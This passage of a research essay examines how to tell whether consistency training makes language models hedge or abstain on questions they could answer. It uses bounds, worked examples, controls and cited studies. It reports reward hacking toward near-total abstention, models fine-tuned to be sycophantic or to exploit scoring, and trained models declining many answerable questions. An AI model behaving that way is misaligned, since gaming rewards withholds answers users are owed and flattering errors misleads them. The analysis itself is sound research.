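Yang and colleagues scored one reply per question, so the cells count a lucky guess as correct just as they do a well-known fact. The later model's over-conservativeness rises by the same amount whether it abstains on a question the earlier model guessed or one it knew.

Splitting the questions by base confidence separates these cases. In an invented example, the base model has a confidence of 0.50 on each of 400 questions and gets 200 right. It has a confidence of 0.95 on each of another 600 and gets 570 right. Two later models each abstain on 115 of the 770 questions the base model got right, so both have an over-conservativeness of 14.9%.

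| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on the 200 low-confidence correct answers | 110 (55%) | 15 (7.5%) |
| Abstentions on the 570 high-confidence correct answers | 5 (0.9%) | 100 (17.5%) |
| Overall over-conservativeness | 14.9% | 14.9% |

Model A's new hedges mostly replace guesses, while many of Model B's replace answers in which the base model had high confidence. A search for Goodhart effects should therefore focus on the high-confidence group, where hedging can prevent few errors.

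Suppose that group contains 1,000 questions with a mean base confidence of 0.95. For simplicity, assume the base model and the checkpoint just before consistency training prefer the same answers and state them without hedging. If the base model is calibrated on these questions, about 50 of its answers are wrong. After consistency training, the model hedges on 120 of the questions. The table compares a model that hedges more often when its answer is wrong with one that hedges indiscriminately.

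| Hedging pattern | Hedges on the 50 wrong answers | Hedges on the 950 correct answers | Share of hedges on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Indiscriminate | 6 | 114 | 5% |

The selective model hedges on 80% of the errors and 8.4% of the correct answers, whereas the indiscriminate one hedges on 12% of each. With an answer key, the two are easy to tell apart. Random hedging would fall on 6 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so 40 hedged errors could hardly be luck, but 9 or 10 would be weak evidence of humility. Even the selective model hedges on two correct answers for every wrong one, because this group contains far more correct answers than errors.

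### A bound that needs no answer key

Some of this reasoning works even when nobody knows which answers are wrong. Let $H$ be the number of new hedges, $W$ the number of questions the earlier model had wrong, and $R$ the number of new hedges on questions it had right. At most $W$ of the hedges can fall on wrong answers, so at least $H - W$ must fall on right ones. If the base model is calibrated on this set, the expected value of $W$ is the sum of its chances of error. Therefore

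$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\ge\; H - \sum_{i}(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the base confidence on question $i$. In the example, the sum is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, so at least 120 − 50 = 70 new hedges fall, in expectation, on questions the earlier model had right. This holds however cleverly the model chooses where to hedge. Even if it caught every error, it would have 70 hedges left over.

Only 70 correct answers are guaranteed among the 120 hedged questions. If the mean confidence on those 120 is also 0.95, adding up their chances of error gives 6 errors and 114 correct answers. But that calculation assumes the model hedges indiscriminately, so that hedged questions are no more likely to be wrong than others with the same base confidence. If the model had learned humility, the hedged questions would be wrong more often than that.

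The bound is informative only when new hedges outnumber expected errors. With 40 new hedges instead of 120, all of them could fall on wrong answers. The number of errors also varies by chance. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of that number is about 7, so there might easily be 60 errors instead of the expected 50. In that case, at least 60 of the 120 hedges would be on right answers.

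Miscalibration is a greater danger. If the base model is right on only 90% of these questions, there are about 100 errors and the bound falls to 20. At 88%, it falls to zero. The bound is therefore useless if the base model is overconfident by 7 percentage points, and base models are more overconfident than that on some question sets.

The bound also does not show whether the hedges were unreasonable. If errors are harmful enough, it may be reasonable for a model to hedge on an answer that is 95% likely to be right.

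### How selecting confident questions inflates the bound

Calibration can fail because of how the investigator picks the confident questions. Suppose the base model gives its preferred answer 98% of the time on 1,000 questions and 80% of the time on another 1,000. In each group, that answer is right as often as the model gives it. The investigator draws ten replies to each question and keeps those on which all ten agree.

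About 817 questions from the first half pass this test, since 0.98¹⁰ is 0.817, and about 107 from the second half pass, since 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107. All 924 have an estimated confidence of 1, which implies that none of the answers are wrong. In fact, about 38 are wrong, with about 16 among the 817 and 21 among the 107 (theounts don't add up to 38 because of rounding). If the later model newly hedges on 60 of these questions, the estimate implies that all 60 hedges fell on right answers. But up to 38 of them could have fallen on wrong answers, so we can conclude only that at least 22 fell on right ones.

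The base model's underlying probabilities are perfectly calibrated in this example. The error comes from using the same ten replies to choose the questions and to measure confidence on them, because questions that get more matching replies by chance are more likely to be chosen. Drawing new replies for the chosen questions removes the bias. On average, 95.9% of the new replies would match the preferred answers, which correctly implies about 38 errors.

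Token probabilities do not have this sampling noise, but they can vary with the wording of the prompt. If an investigator tries several prompts and keeps questions that score highly on any of them, the same bias returns. One remedy is to select questions with some prompts and measure confidence with others. Fewer samples make the bias worse, as does a stricter cutoff if few questions truly meet it.

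### How selective trained abstention is

Studies that deliberately train models to abstain give a sense of how selectively models can learn to hedge. The studies below all start from instruction-tuned models rather than pretrained base models, although several call their starting point "base". Some of these starting models may therefore already have learned to hedge.

Thakur and colleagues tested models trained with Trust-Align, a method that uses preference optimization to teach a model to answer from supplied documents and abstain when they lack the answer. Their benchmark has 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones, and each model received five passages from a game's wiki with every question. For a three-billion-parameter model, Trust-Align raised abstention on the unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model also declined 395 of the 700 answerable ones.

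The 395 questions that the trained model declined were only slightly harder than average for the earlier model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With half credit for partly correct answers, the earlier model scored 43.2% on them and 49.1% on all 700, which works out to about 57% on the questions the trained model still attempted. Although the trained model declined more than half of the answerable questions, its accuracy on the rest was only slightly higher than the earlier model's. It scored 52.2% on the questions it attempted, and the earlier model scored 50.3% on its own attempts.

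The two figures for the earlier model imply that it declined only about 2% of the answerable questions, since 49.1/50.3 is 0.976. Training therefore raised abstention by about 54 percentage points on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The trained model could still tell them apart, as it declined far more of the unanswerable ones, but most of this distinction was already present before training. The main change was a general shift toward abstaining.

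The next table compares the earlier model's error rate on the questions that the trained model declined with the earlier model's error rate on the whole set. If the trained model declined questions at random, the ratio of the first rate to the second would be about 1. The figures for Yang and colleagues' Multisample method are upper limits calculated from its scores. Their second question set contains search queries and was not part of the training.

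| Study and question set | Errors among declined questions | Errors overall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, TriviaQA | up to 60% | 26% | up to 2.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, search queries | up to 73% | 50% | up to 1.4 |
| Thakur and colleagues, 3B model | 57% | 51% | 1.1 |
| Thakur and colleagues, 7B model | 48% | 42% | 1.1 |

The ratios are not strictly comparable, because the highest possible ratio is lower when errors are common. In the earlier example, where 5% of answers were wrong, the selective model had a ratio of 6.7. Thakur and colleagues also point out that Trust-Align was built for a different setting. It teaches a model to abstain when the documents lack the answer, whereas their benchmark accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. Even so, a low ratio in a consistency-trained model would not by itself suggest that the consistency objective caused it, since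 training aimed at appropriate abstention can also produce a low ratio.

### How the reward shapes abstention

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to recognize questions that lack necessary information, such as a math problem with an undefined variable. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1 point. On unanswerable questions, abstaining earned 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. Any reply in the required format earned 1 more point.

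On a separate test set, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while its rate on answerable ones rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the two rates reached 82.4% and 36.2%. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of training, the rates were 4.4% and 0.5%. Abstention thus depended heavily on the rewards and the mix of questions. The rewards also relied on labels showing which questions had answers, and pure consistency training has no such labels.

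The rise from 18.8% to 20.4% doesn't show how many hedges were new. The trained model might have abstained on all the same answerable questions as before and on another 1.6%. At the other extreme, it might have answered every question the earlier model abstained on and abstained on a different 20.4%. Only a question-by-question table can distinguish these cases.

The prompt can also produce part of the apparent effect of training. Thakur and colleagues ran Abstain-R1 with the prompt template from its training, and it correctly abstained on 87.7% of their unanswerable questions. The original Qwen model abstained on 35.7% with their standard prompt and 75.7% with the Abstain-R1 template. The template accounts for 40 of the 52 percentage points between the two models.

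Other researchers have based rewards on agreement among a model's own replies, which is closer to consistency training. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) had a model give ten answers to each question and mark each one "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as an abstention. They grouped the answers by meaning, then rewarded "sure" answers in groups of five or more and "unsure" answers in smaller groups. This reward doesn't check answers against a correct one, so An and Xu added a second reward for accuracy.

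When An and Xu set the weight of the accuracy reward to zero, the model abstained on almost every question. They call this reward hacking, because the model could earn the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure". Ten matching answers marked "sure" would have earned just as much, so the model did not have to abstain to earn the reward. The experiment did not reward agreement directly, but it shows that a label-free reward based on agreement can lead to near-total abstention.

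Abstention can also spread to questions unlike those used in training. An and Xu tested an older method, SE-Tuning, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning and trains it to abstain where they vary most. After they trained a Llama 3 model this way on fill-in-the-blank facts, the share of TriviaQA questions it answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 24.0%. With their own method, including the accuracy reward, the share fell only to 61.7%.

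Yu and colleagues used correct answers more directly, rewarding correct replies for agreeing with the model's other replies and wrong ones for disagreeing, on top of a reward for being correct. Abstentions earned nothing from the correctness reward, and the trained models abstained in at most 0.1% of replies on any question set.

Rewarding Doubt, a comparison method developed by other researchers, had a very different result. It trains a model to state its confidence in each answer and scores that confidence by log loss, the penalty used in pretraining, with limits that keep the loss finite.

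This encourages a model that always answers to state its confidence honestly. But "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, so a model that abstains and states a confidence of 0 has a loss of about 0, the lowest possible. A model that answers with a 60% chance of being right and honestly states 0.6 has an expected loss of about 0.67. Abstaining therefore gives a lower loss than answering with honest confidence, unless the model is nearly certain.

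After training with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a Mistral model abstained on 34.5% of the test questions, up from at most 1.7% of replies before training. Yu and colleagues say only that the abstentions are consistent with the form of the reward. A Llama model trained the same way abstained on just 6.9%. Both models had learned to state a confidence of 0 on many questions, but the Llama model usually still gave an answer, so an incentive to abstain can affect models very differently.

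The Mistral model's accuracy suggests that it abstained selectively on HotpotQA but perhaps not elsewhere. On HotpotQA, it got 24.6% of all questions right both before and after training, so its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose to about 38%. On NQ-Open, a set of search queries it had not trained on, it abstained on 27.6% of questions. Its overall accuracy fell from 41.9% to 19.3%, and about 27% of the answers it still gave were right. Yu and colleagues scored the original model on sampled replies and the trained one on its single most likely reply, so the comparison is approximate. Overall accuracy also cannot show whether the trained model abstained mainly on questions it used to get right or gave worse answers to the rest.

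## Separating the consistency objective from the rest of training

A table of new hedges shows how a model's replies changed, but not why. If the earlier model is the base model, other training stages may be responsible, some of which make a model abstain more and others less. Even if the earlier model is the checkpoint just before consistency training, that training introduces new text and a new reply format as well as the consistency objective. To attribute new hedging to the objective, an investigator has to estimate how much hedging would have changed without it.

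### Abstention that the prompt triggers

The format of a question can make a tuned model abstain even when it could answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some facts. Half the conclusions were true, so guessing would get 50% right. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the puzzles, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

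Ling and colleagues then repeated the puzzles on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right. The follow-up message also told them that they should pay more attention and that the puzzle could be solved by reasoning, so the second attempt may have helped in addition to the removal of the option.

To estimate how many answers the models had known, the researchers assumed that a model knows a share α of the answers and guesses the rest:

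$$\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha) = 0.66 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = 0.32$$

On this assumption, the model knew the answer but withheld it in about a third of the abstentions. But a model with a 66% chance of being right on every puzzle would get the same score without being sure of any answer. Abstaining could then be reasonable if mistakes were serious enough. Splitting the puzzles by an earlier model's confidence would help distinguish the two cases.

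Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever its label. However, they still asked in the instructions whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so the models had a reason to read the unrelated word as "undetermined". The models also picked "Unknown" on 85.1% of the puzzles for which it was the correct answer, so they were not choosing it blindly. The exact rates may not carry over to the public versions of these models, because the researchers used copies on a partner company's servers and say these performed very differently from the public versions.

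To see where the behavior comes from, Ling and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 4 at four sizes. In the two smallest models, tuning raised both puzzle accuracy and abstention. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. As the models got larger, the tuned versions abstained less and the base versions more, and the gap nearly closed in the two largest. Comparing base and tuned models would therefore show many new abstentions in a small Gemma and few in a large one, even without a consistency objective. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, which were in plain text for the base models and chat format for the tuned ones.

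They also applied a logit lens to three versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A logit lens uses a model's output layer to turn the internal state at each layer into token probabilities. They measured how much the extra option raised the log odds of "Unknown" against the two definite answers. At the last layer, the rise was 11.7 in the version with supervised instruction tuning, 5.4 in the base model and 0.6 in a version trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone. Most of the rise appeared in the last eight of 33 layers.

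Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that supervised tuning causes most of the extra abstention. The figures measure how much each version responds to being offered "Unknown" as an option, not how often it abstains, because "Unknown" starts with a tiny probability when the prompt doesn't offer it. The supervised version had also been fine-tuned earlier as a Think model, so its result reflects more than one stage of training.

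A single line in the prompt can matter even more. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked 12 open checkpoints short factual questions and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. The checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With no rule about when to abstain, the same line raised the rate from 4% to 54%. With the line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

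Moon also trained Olmo 3 to follow such thresholds, and the trained model answered 1% of questions at the 75% threshold. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered 93% to 94%. Whether a model shows a hedge it learned in training may therefore depend on the prompt's wording, so the comparison is worth repeating with several prompts.

### How other training stages change hedging

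Moon's 12 checkpoints come from four model families, each tested after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimization and in its final release. The table gives two measures for each stage. Overconfidence is the average probability the model gave its chosen option on multiple-choice questions, minus its accuracy on them. Abstention is the share of short factual questions on which the model abstained when told to do so if its confidence was below 75%. The prompt for this measure did not include the extra line about format.

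| Model family | Overconfidence: supervised → preference → final | Abstention: supervised → preference → final |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.184 → 0.262 → 0.271 | 48% → 70% → 70% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.189 → 0.252 → 0.274 | 5% → 6% → 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.103 → 0.238 → 0.271 | 3% → 3% → 5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.160 → 0.254 → 0.230 | 7% → 12% → 10% |

Preference optimization raised overconfidence in all four families, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed. In Olmo 3, abstention also rose by 22 points at this stage, so whether the model looked more or less cautious depended on the measure. Much of the overconfidence seems to come from sharper probabilities, since choosing a separate temperature for each checkpoint nearly removed the difference in calibration. Moon describes the comparisons between stages as observational because the stages differ in data as well as objectives.

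Post-training can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five base models and their tuned versions about 22,000 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers to which the model assigned an average token probability of at least 0.95. Each base model produced 38 to 104 of these errors, and the tuned models produced 10 to 35 times as many.

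To check the role of the chat format, Huang and colleagues also gave tuned models the base models' prompts.

| Model | Base, few-shot prompt | Tuned, same prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that the new weights account for most of the increase in confident errors, but their counts support this only for Mistral. With the same prompt, Mistral's tuned model made 801 more confident errors than its base model, just over half of the total increase of 1,567. The share is 34% for Qwen and 15% for Llama. The rest of each increase appeared only when the prompt changed to chat format.

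The same study also measured semantic entropy, which is how widely a model's sampled answers spread across different meanings. In the base models, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. In the tuned models, the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, because they often repeated the same wrong answer. If consistency training made a model abstain when its sampled answers disagree, the abstentions would track errors fairly well in a model like these base models and hardly at all in one like the tuned models. Whether the training appears to improve hedging can therefore depend on the starting checkpoint.

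Training for reasoning tends to reduce abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer because they lacked a necessary detail or rested on a false premise. Two reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the instruction-tuned models they were trained from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *AbstentionBench* counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so its measure is close to hedging in general. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it cannot.

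Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 through its training stages. Post-training as a whole improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, made it worse. Moon found that how often Tülu 3 abstained on answerable questions barely changed at that stage. A comparison should report abstention on the two types of question separately, because abstaining less is a loss of warranted caution when questions are unanswerable but may be an improvement when they are answerable.

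### Training on the same data with different objectives

A stronger test changes the objective and keeps the starting model and the problems the same. Self-distillation offers a useful example because it is closely related to consistency training. A "teacher" copy of the model sees a question $x$ together with extra context $c$, such as a correct solution, and a "student" copy sees only the question. Training brings the student's prediction for each token closer to the teacher's:

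$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{sg}\bigl[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\bigr]\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over the next token, and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. As in bias-augmented consistency training, the model learns to respond the same way to two prompts, one of which contains extra material. The main difference is that here the extra material can include the right answer.

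Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten words that often mark uncertainty, including "maybe", "wait" and "check". On 100 math problems, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model used 182.5 of these words per reply without the solution and 8.8 when it could see the solution. Much of this drop came from reply length, which fell from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. The rate also fell, from about 14 to about 5 per 1,000 tokens.

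That experiment changed only the prompt, but training on the resulting text had a lasting effect. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct replies written without help, and separately on 800 correct replies written with the solution provided. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after the first and to 20.2% after the second. Both sets were correct and came from the same model, so neither correctness nor source explains the difference. However, the replies differed in both length and use of uncertainty words, and this comparison alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

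They also compared self-distillation with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores a model's attempts at a problem against one another. Both methods used the same math problems. In the seven-billion-parameter model, GRPO slightly increased the number of uncertainty words, and self-distillation reduced it. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on, both methods reduced the number, but self-distillation reduced it more. With reasoning mode off, GRPO increased it.

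Without the GRPO run, an investigator might have attributed the whole reduction in Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode to self-distillation. A control from a different model could also mislead, because GRPO's own effect changed direction with the starting model. These words appear in the middle of the reasoning, so Kim and colleagues did not show that the models hedged less in their final answers.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used a similar design to compare calibration, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, whereas reinforcement learning gave an AUROC of 0.809. Supervised fine-tuning worsened calibration in the earlier LLaMA experiment, but that experiment started from a base model, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning and had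 more calibration to regain.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from a larger model, each starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and using the same mixture of reasoning problems. Differences between the methods therefore can't come from the starting model or the choice of problems. They could still come from the text of the replies, since supervised fine-tuning uses prepared solutions and the other two methods use the model's own attempts. This matters a great deal for hedging, because a model can pick up cautious phrases from the replies it trains on.

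### The UK AI Security Institute's study

Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a control with closely matched text. Their study asked whether consistency training makes existing misbehavior better or worse. They first fine-tuned models to misbehave in one of four ways:

- Sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- Reward hacking, in which it exploits flaws in the way a task is scored.
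- Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, leads to harmful behavior more broadly.
- Spurious correlation, in which it relies on a misleading cue, such as the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review.

The study then applied consistency training and measured how often the model still misbehaved. It covered seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 602 runs. The smaller models had five random seeds for each condition, and the 70-billion-parameter models had one.

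Five of the seven methods, all except BCT and ACT, had the model produce new replies and then fine-tuned it on them. Self-confidence samples three replies and keeps the one with the highest average log probability. Diverse decoding generates candidates in several ways and uses a small ranking model to choose among them. Multi-view consistency keeps a reply only if the model gives a matching answer in another format. In self-refinement, the model revises its own draft, and in self-rewarding, it grades its reply and adds the grade to the training text.

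The direction of the effect depended on the behavior. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Reliance on the spurious cue fell in half of the runs, as it would if training had no systematic effect.

For the control, Africa and Mani had the model write one reply to each prompt by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They fine-tuned the model on these replies without scoring, comparing or filtering them. The table shows the average change in misbehavior, in percentage points, for the control and the five methods that generate replies.

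| Training | Reward hacking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Control: greedy replies | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | +6.0 |

The five methods reduced reward hacking by an average of 9.1 points, and the control, which fine-tuned the model on its own unselected replies, reduced it by 7.1. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from fine-tuning a model on its own replies. The self-confidence method reduced reward hacking by 2.8 points, less than the control did, but without the control one might have credited that reduction to the method. Diverse decoding and BCT both reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control in comparisons between runs with the same model and seed.

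Sycophancy shows the opposite pattern, rising with four of the five methods but not, on average, with the control. Africa and Mani infer that scoring or selecting replies contributes to the rise, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in the paired comparison, and sycophancy fell in just 6 of the 20 control runs, even though the average change was slightly negative. Most of the consistency methods also sampled replies at random, whereas the control used greedy decoding. The exception, self-refinement, starts from a greedy draft and had the largest rise.

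The study did not measure hedging. Besides the four kinds of misbehavior, it tracked scores on MMLU, a graduate-level science test, TruthfulQA and a test of compliance with harmful requests. None of these tests counts abstentions or qualified statements, or measures calibration. The control would still suit a study of hedging, because many consistency methods end by fine-tuning a model on its own output, and this step can change how often the model hedges even without any comparison between replies.

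### Which control to run

Subtracting a greedy control removes part of the effect that an investigator may want to measure. Suppose a model has two possible replies to a question, "1883" with probability 0.6 and "Unknown" with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding always yields "1883", so training on it makes that answer more common and the replies more consistent. If the probabilities were reversed, the control would teach the model to abstain. Subtracting the control therefore isolates the effect of scoring and selection, but excludes the more general effect of concentrating on the most likely reply.

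A control that trains on one randomly sampled reply per prompt avoids this problem. If the model samples replies $y$ from its own distribution $p_\theta$, the average direction in which fine-tuning first pushes the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Training on random samples therefore has no initial tendency to favor answers or hedges. Hedging can still drift because the sample is finite and the model may see each reply several times, but a control run is meant to capture such side effects. Using both controls would show how much new hedging comes from further fine-tuning, how much from favoring the most likely reply, and how much from the way the consistency method chooses replies.

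Other methods need different controls. The control for BCT can train on the same clean replies, paired with the clean prompts instead of the wrapped ones. For reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward, the control can reward the same number of replies chosen at random. ACT is harder to match because its loss is computed by comparing internal states, not from replies.

In each case, the runs should start from the checkpoint just before consistency training and use the same prompts, number of steps and learning rate. The starting point can change the result. In Africa and Mani's study, the five reply-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned version. The result can also depend on model size. Reward hacking rose in all ten of their runs with 70-billion-parameter models,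 by 23 points on average, but fell in most runs with smaller models.

Several seeds are needed because individual runs vary so much. Self-refinement raised sycophancy by 7.8 points on average, but the standard deviation across models and seeds was 16.8, so a single run could easily have shown a decrease. We have no reason to assume that hedging varies less.

Intermediate checkpoints show when hedging begins and whether the runs separate gradually or all at once. Africa and Mani found that average scores on MMLU and the harmful-request test barely changed between the first pass over the data and the last, and they suggest that consistency training has its effect early. An investigator should therefore save several checkpoints during the first pass. These checkpoints also allow two runs to be compared at the same KL divergence from the starting model. If the consistency run moved further in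 the same number of steps, its extra hedging might reflect the distance and not the objective.

Tracking accuracy along with hedging is also important. Africa and Mani report an average MMLU score of about 0.52 for models trained with the five reply-generating methods, 0.28 for ACT and 0.26 for BCT. Random guessing would score 0.25. Their averages by model do not fit these figures well, so the size of the loss is uncertain. If consistency training did damage a model this badly, the model could reasonably hedge on questions it used to answer, because it would have lost the knowledge to answer them.

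### A worked example

Suppose an investigator sorts questions before training by whether the base model was confident or uncertain. The checkpoint just before consistency training hedges on 3% of the base-confident questions and 20% of the base-uncertain ones (these numbers are invented). The investigator then starts two training runs from that checkpoint, one with the consistency objective and one without it.

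| Questions | Before training | With the objective | Control run | Effect of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-confident | 3% | 15% | 7% | 8 points |
| Base-uncertain | 20% | 30% | 28% | 2 points |

The last column is a difference-in-differences, the change in one run minus the change in the other. If $h$ is the hedging rate for a group of questions $g$, the estimate is

$$\Delta_g = \bigl(h_g^{\text{objective}} - h_g^{\text{before}}\bigr) - \bigl(h_g^{\text{control}} - h_g^{\text{before}}\bigr)$$

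The effect is (15 − 3) − (7 − 3) = 8 points for the base-confident questions and (30 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 2 points for the base-uncertain ones. Both runs start from the same checkpoint, so the starting rate cancels and the effect equals the difference between the two final rates. The starting rate is still useful for showing how much hedging changed in the control.

Hedging rose by 12 points on questions where the base model was confident and by 10 points where it was uncertain. The control accounts for 4 of the 12 points and 8 of the 10, leaving increases of 8 and 2 points. Without the control, the before-and-after comparison would have misleadingly suggested a general rise in caution.

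A model that had learned humility would usually add more hedges on questions where the base model was uncertain than on those where it was confident, since a calibrated base model makes more errors when it is uncertain. Finding more of the extra hedges in the confident group is therefore a reason to suspect the consistency objective, but it does not show whether those hedges fell on right or wrong answers. That requires an answer key or a bound on the number of errors.

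The contrast holds for odds ratios as well as percentage-point differences, which can mislead because rates of 3% and 20% have different amounts of room to change. For base-confident questions, the odds of hedging are 15/85 with the objective and 7/93 in the control, a ratio of 2.3. For base-uncertain questions, they are 30/70 and 28/72, a ratio of 1.1.

Whether the effects can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of seeds and how much the results vary between them. Suppose each run has five seeds, and the final hedging rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(9/5 + 9/5), or about 1.9 points. An effect of 8 points would then be hard to explain by chance, but an effect of 2 points could easily be chance. With one seed per run, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, and even the 8-point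 effect would be doubtful.

### What the subtraction assumes

The estimate assumes that the runs differ only in the consistency objective. Cautious phrases that a reranker or revision step adds to the consistency run's replies are part of the method's effect. But if the developer also added cautious demonstrations to that run alone, the subtraction would wrongly include their effect in the estimate for the objective. The investigator therefore has to decide which parts of the method count as the objective before choosing a control.

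The comparison also assumes that hedges are equally easy to detect in both runs. Consistency training may lead a model to hedge with one stock phrase, such as "Sources differ", while the control model hedges in many different ways. A detector that recognizes the stock phrase but misses half of the other hedges would measure the control's hedging rate as 3.5% instead of 7%, inflating the effect on base-confident questions from 8 points to 11.5. Human raters who do not know which run produced each reply can check the detector's results on a sample from both.

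Errors in sorting the questions are less damaging. Both runs use the same groups, so questions that looked base-confident only by luck do not create a difference between the runs. They do, however, mix uncertain questions into the confident group. If a quarter of that group were really uncertain, its measured effect would be 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 points instead of 8, and the contrast between the groups would shrink from 6 points to 4.5. Measuring base confidence with more samples reduces this problem, but it cannot correct a base model that is confidently wrong.

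Finally, the prompt must leave room for hedging to change. Moon's checkpoints abstained on more than 90% of questions when the prompt named "I abstain" as a possible reply. If both runs abstained that often, subtracting one rate from the other would show almost no effect of the objective, even if the models hedged very differently in ordinary conversation.

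## Whether a new hedge on a confidently answered question shows a Goodhart effect

A control run can show that the consistency objective caused extra hedging. It can't show that the hedging is a fault, because an objective can also teach a model something useful. To call a new hedge a Goodhart effect, an investigator has to argue that the model had no good reason to hedge. Take the Krakatoa question again, where the base model gave "1883" a probability of 0.95 and the consistency-trained model replied that sources differ. The argument has five premises:

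1. The base model answered with high confidence.
2. High confidence from this base model is reliable on questions of this kind.
3. The trained model still has the knowledge behind the answer.
4. Training gave the model no new reason for doubt.
5. The model's standard for committing to an answer has not changed for a good reason.

If all five premises are true, the hedge doesn't reflect uncertainty, and the consistency objective becomes a likely cause. The investigator can measure the base model's confidence directly, but the other four premises need further evidence, and each fails on some kinds of question. If each of those four were 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true would be about 66% if they were independent and could be as low as 60% if they weren't.

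### A misconception that many texts repeat

Suppose the question is how much of their brain people use. The base model gives "10%" a probability of 0.9, and the trained model replies that estimates vary. People use all of it, so the hedge is poor but still better than the base model's answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called errors like the base model's imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that the training text makes likely. They expected larger models to repeat them more often.

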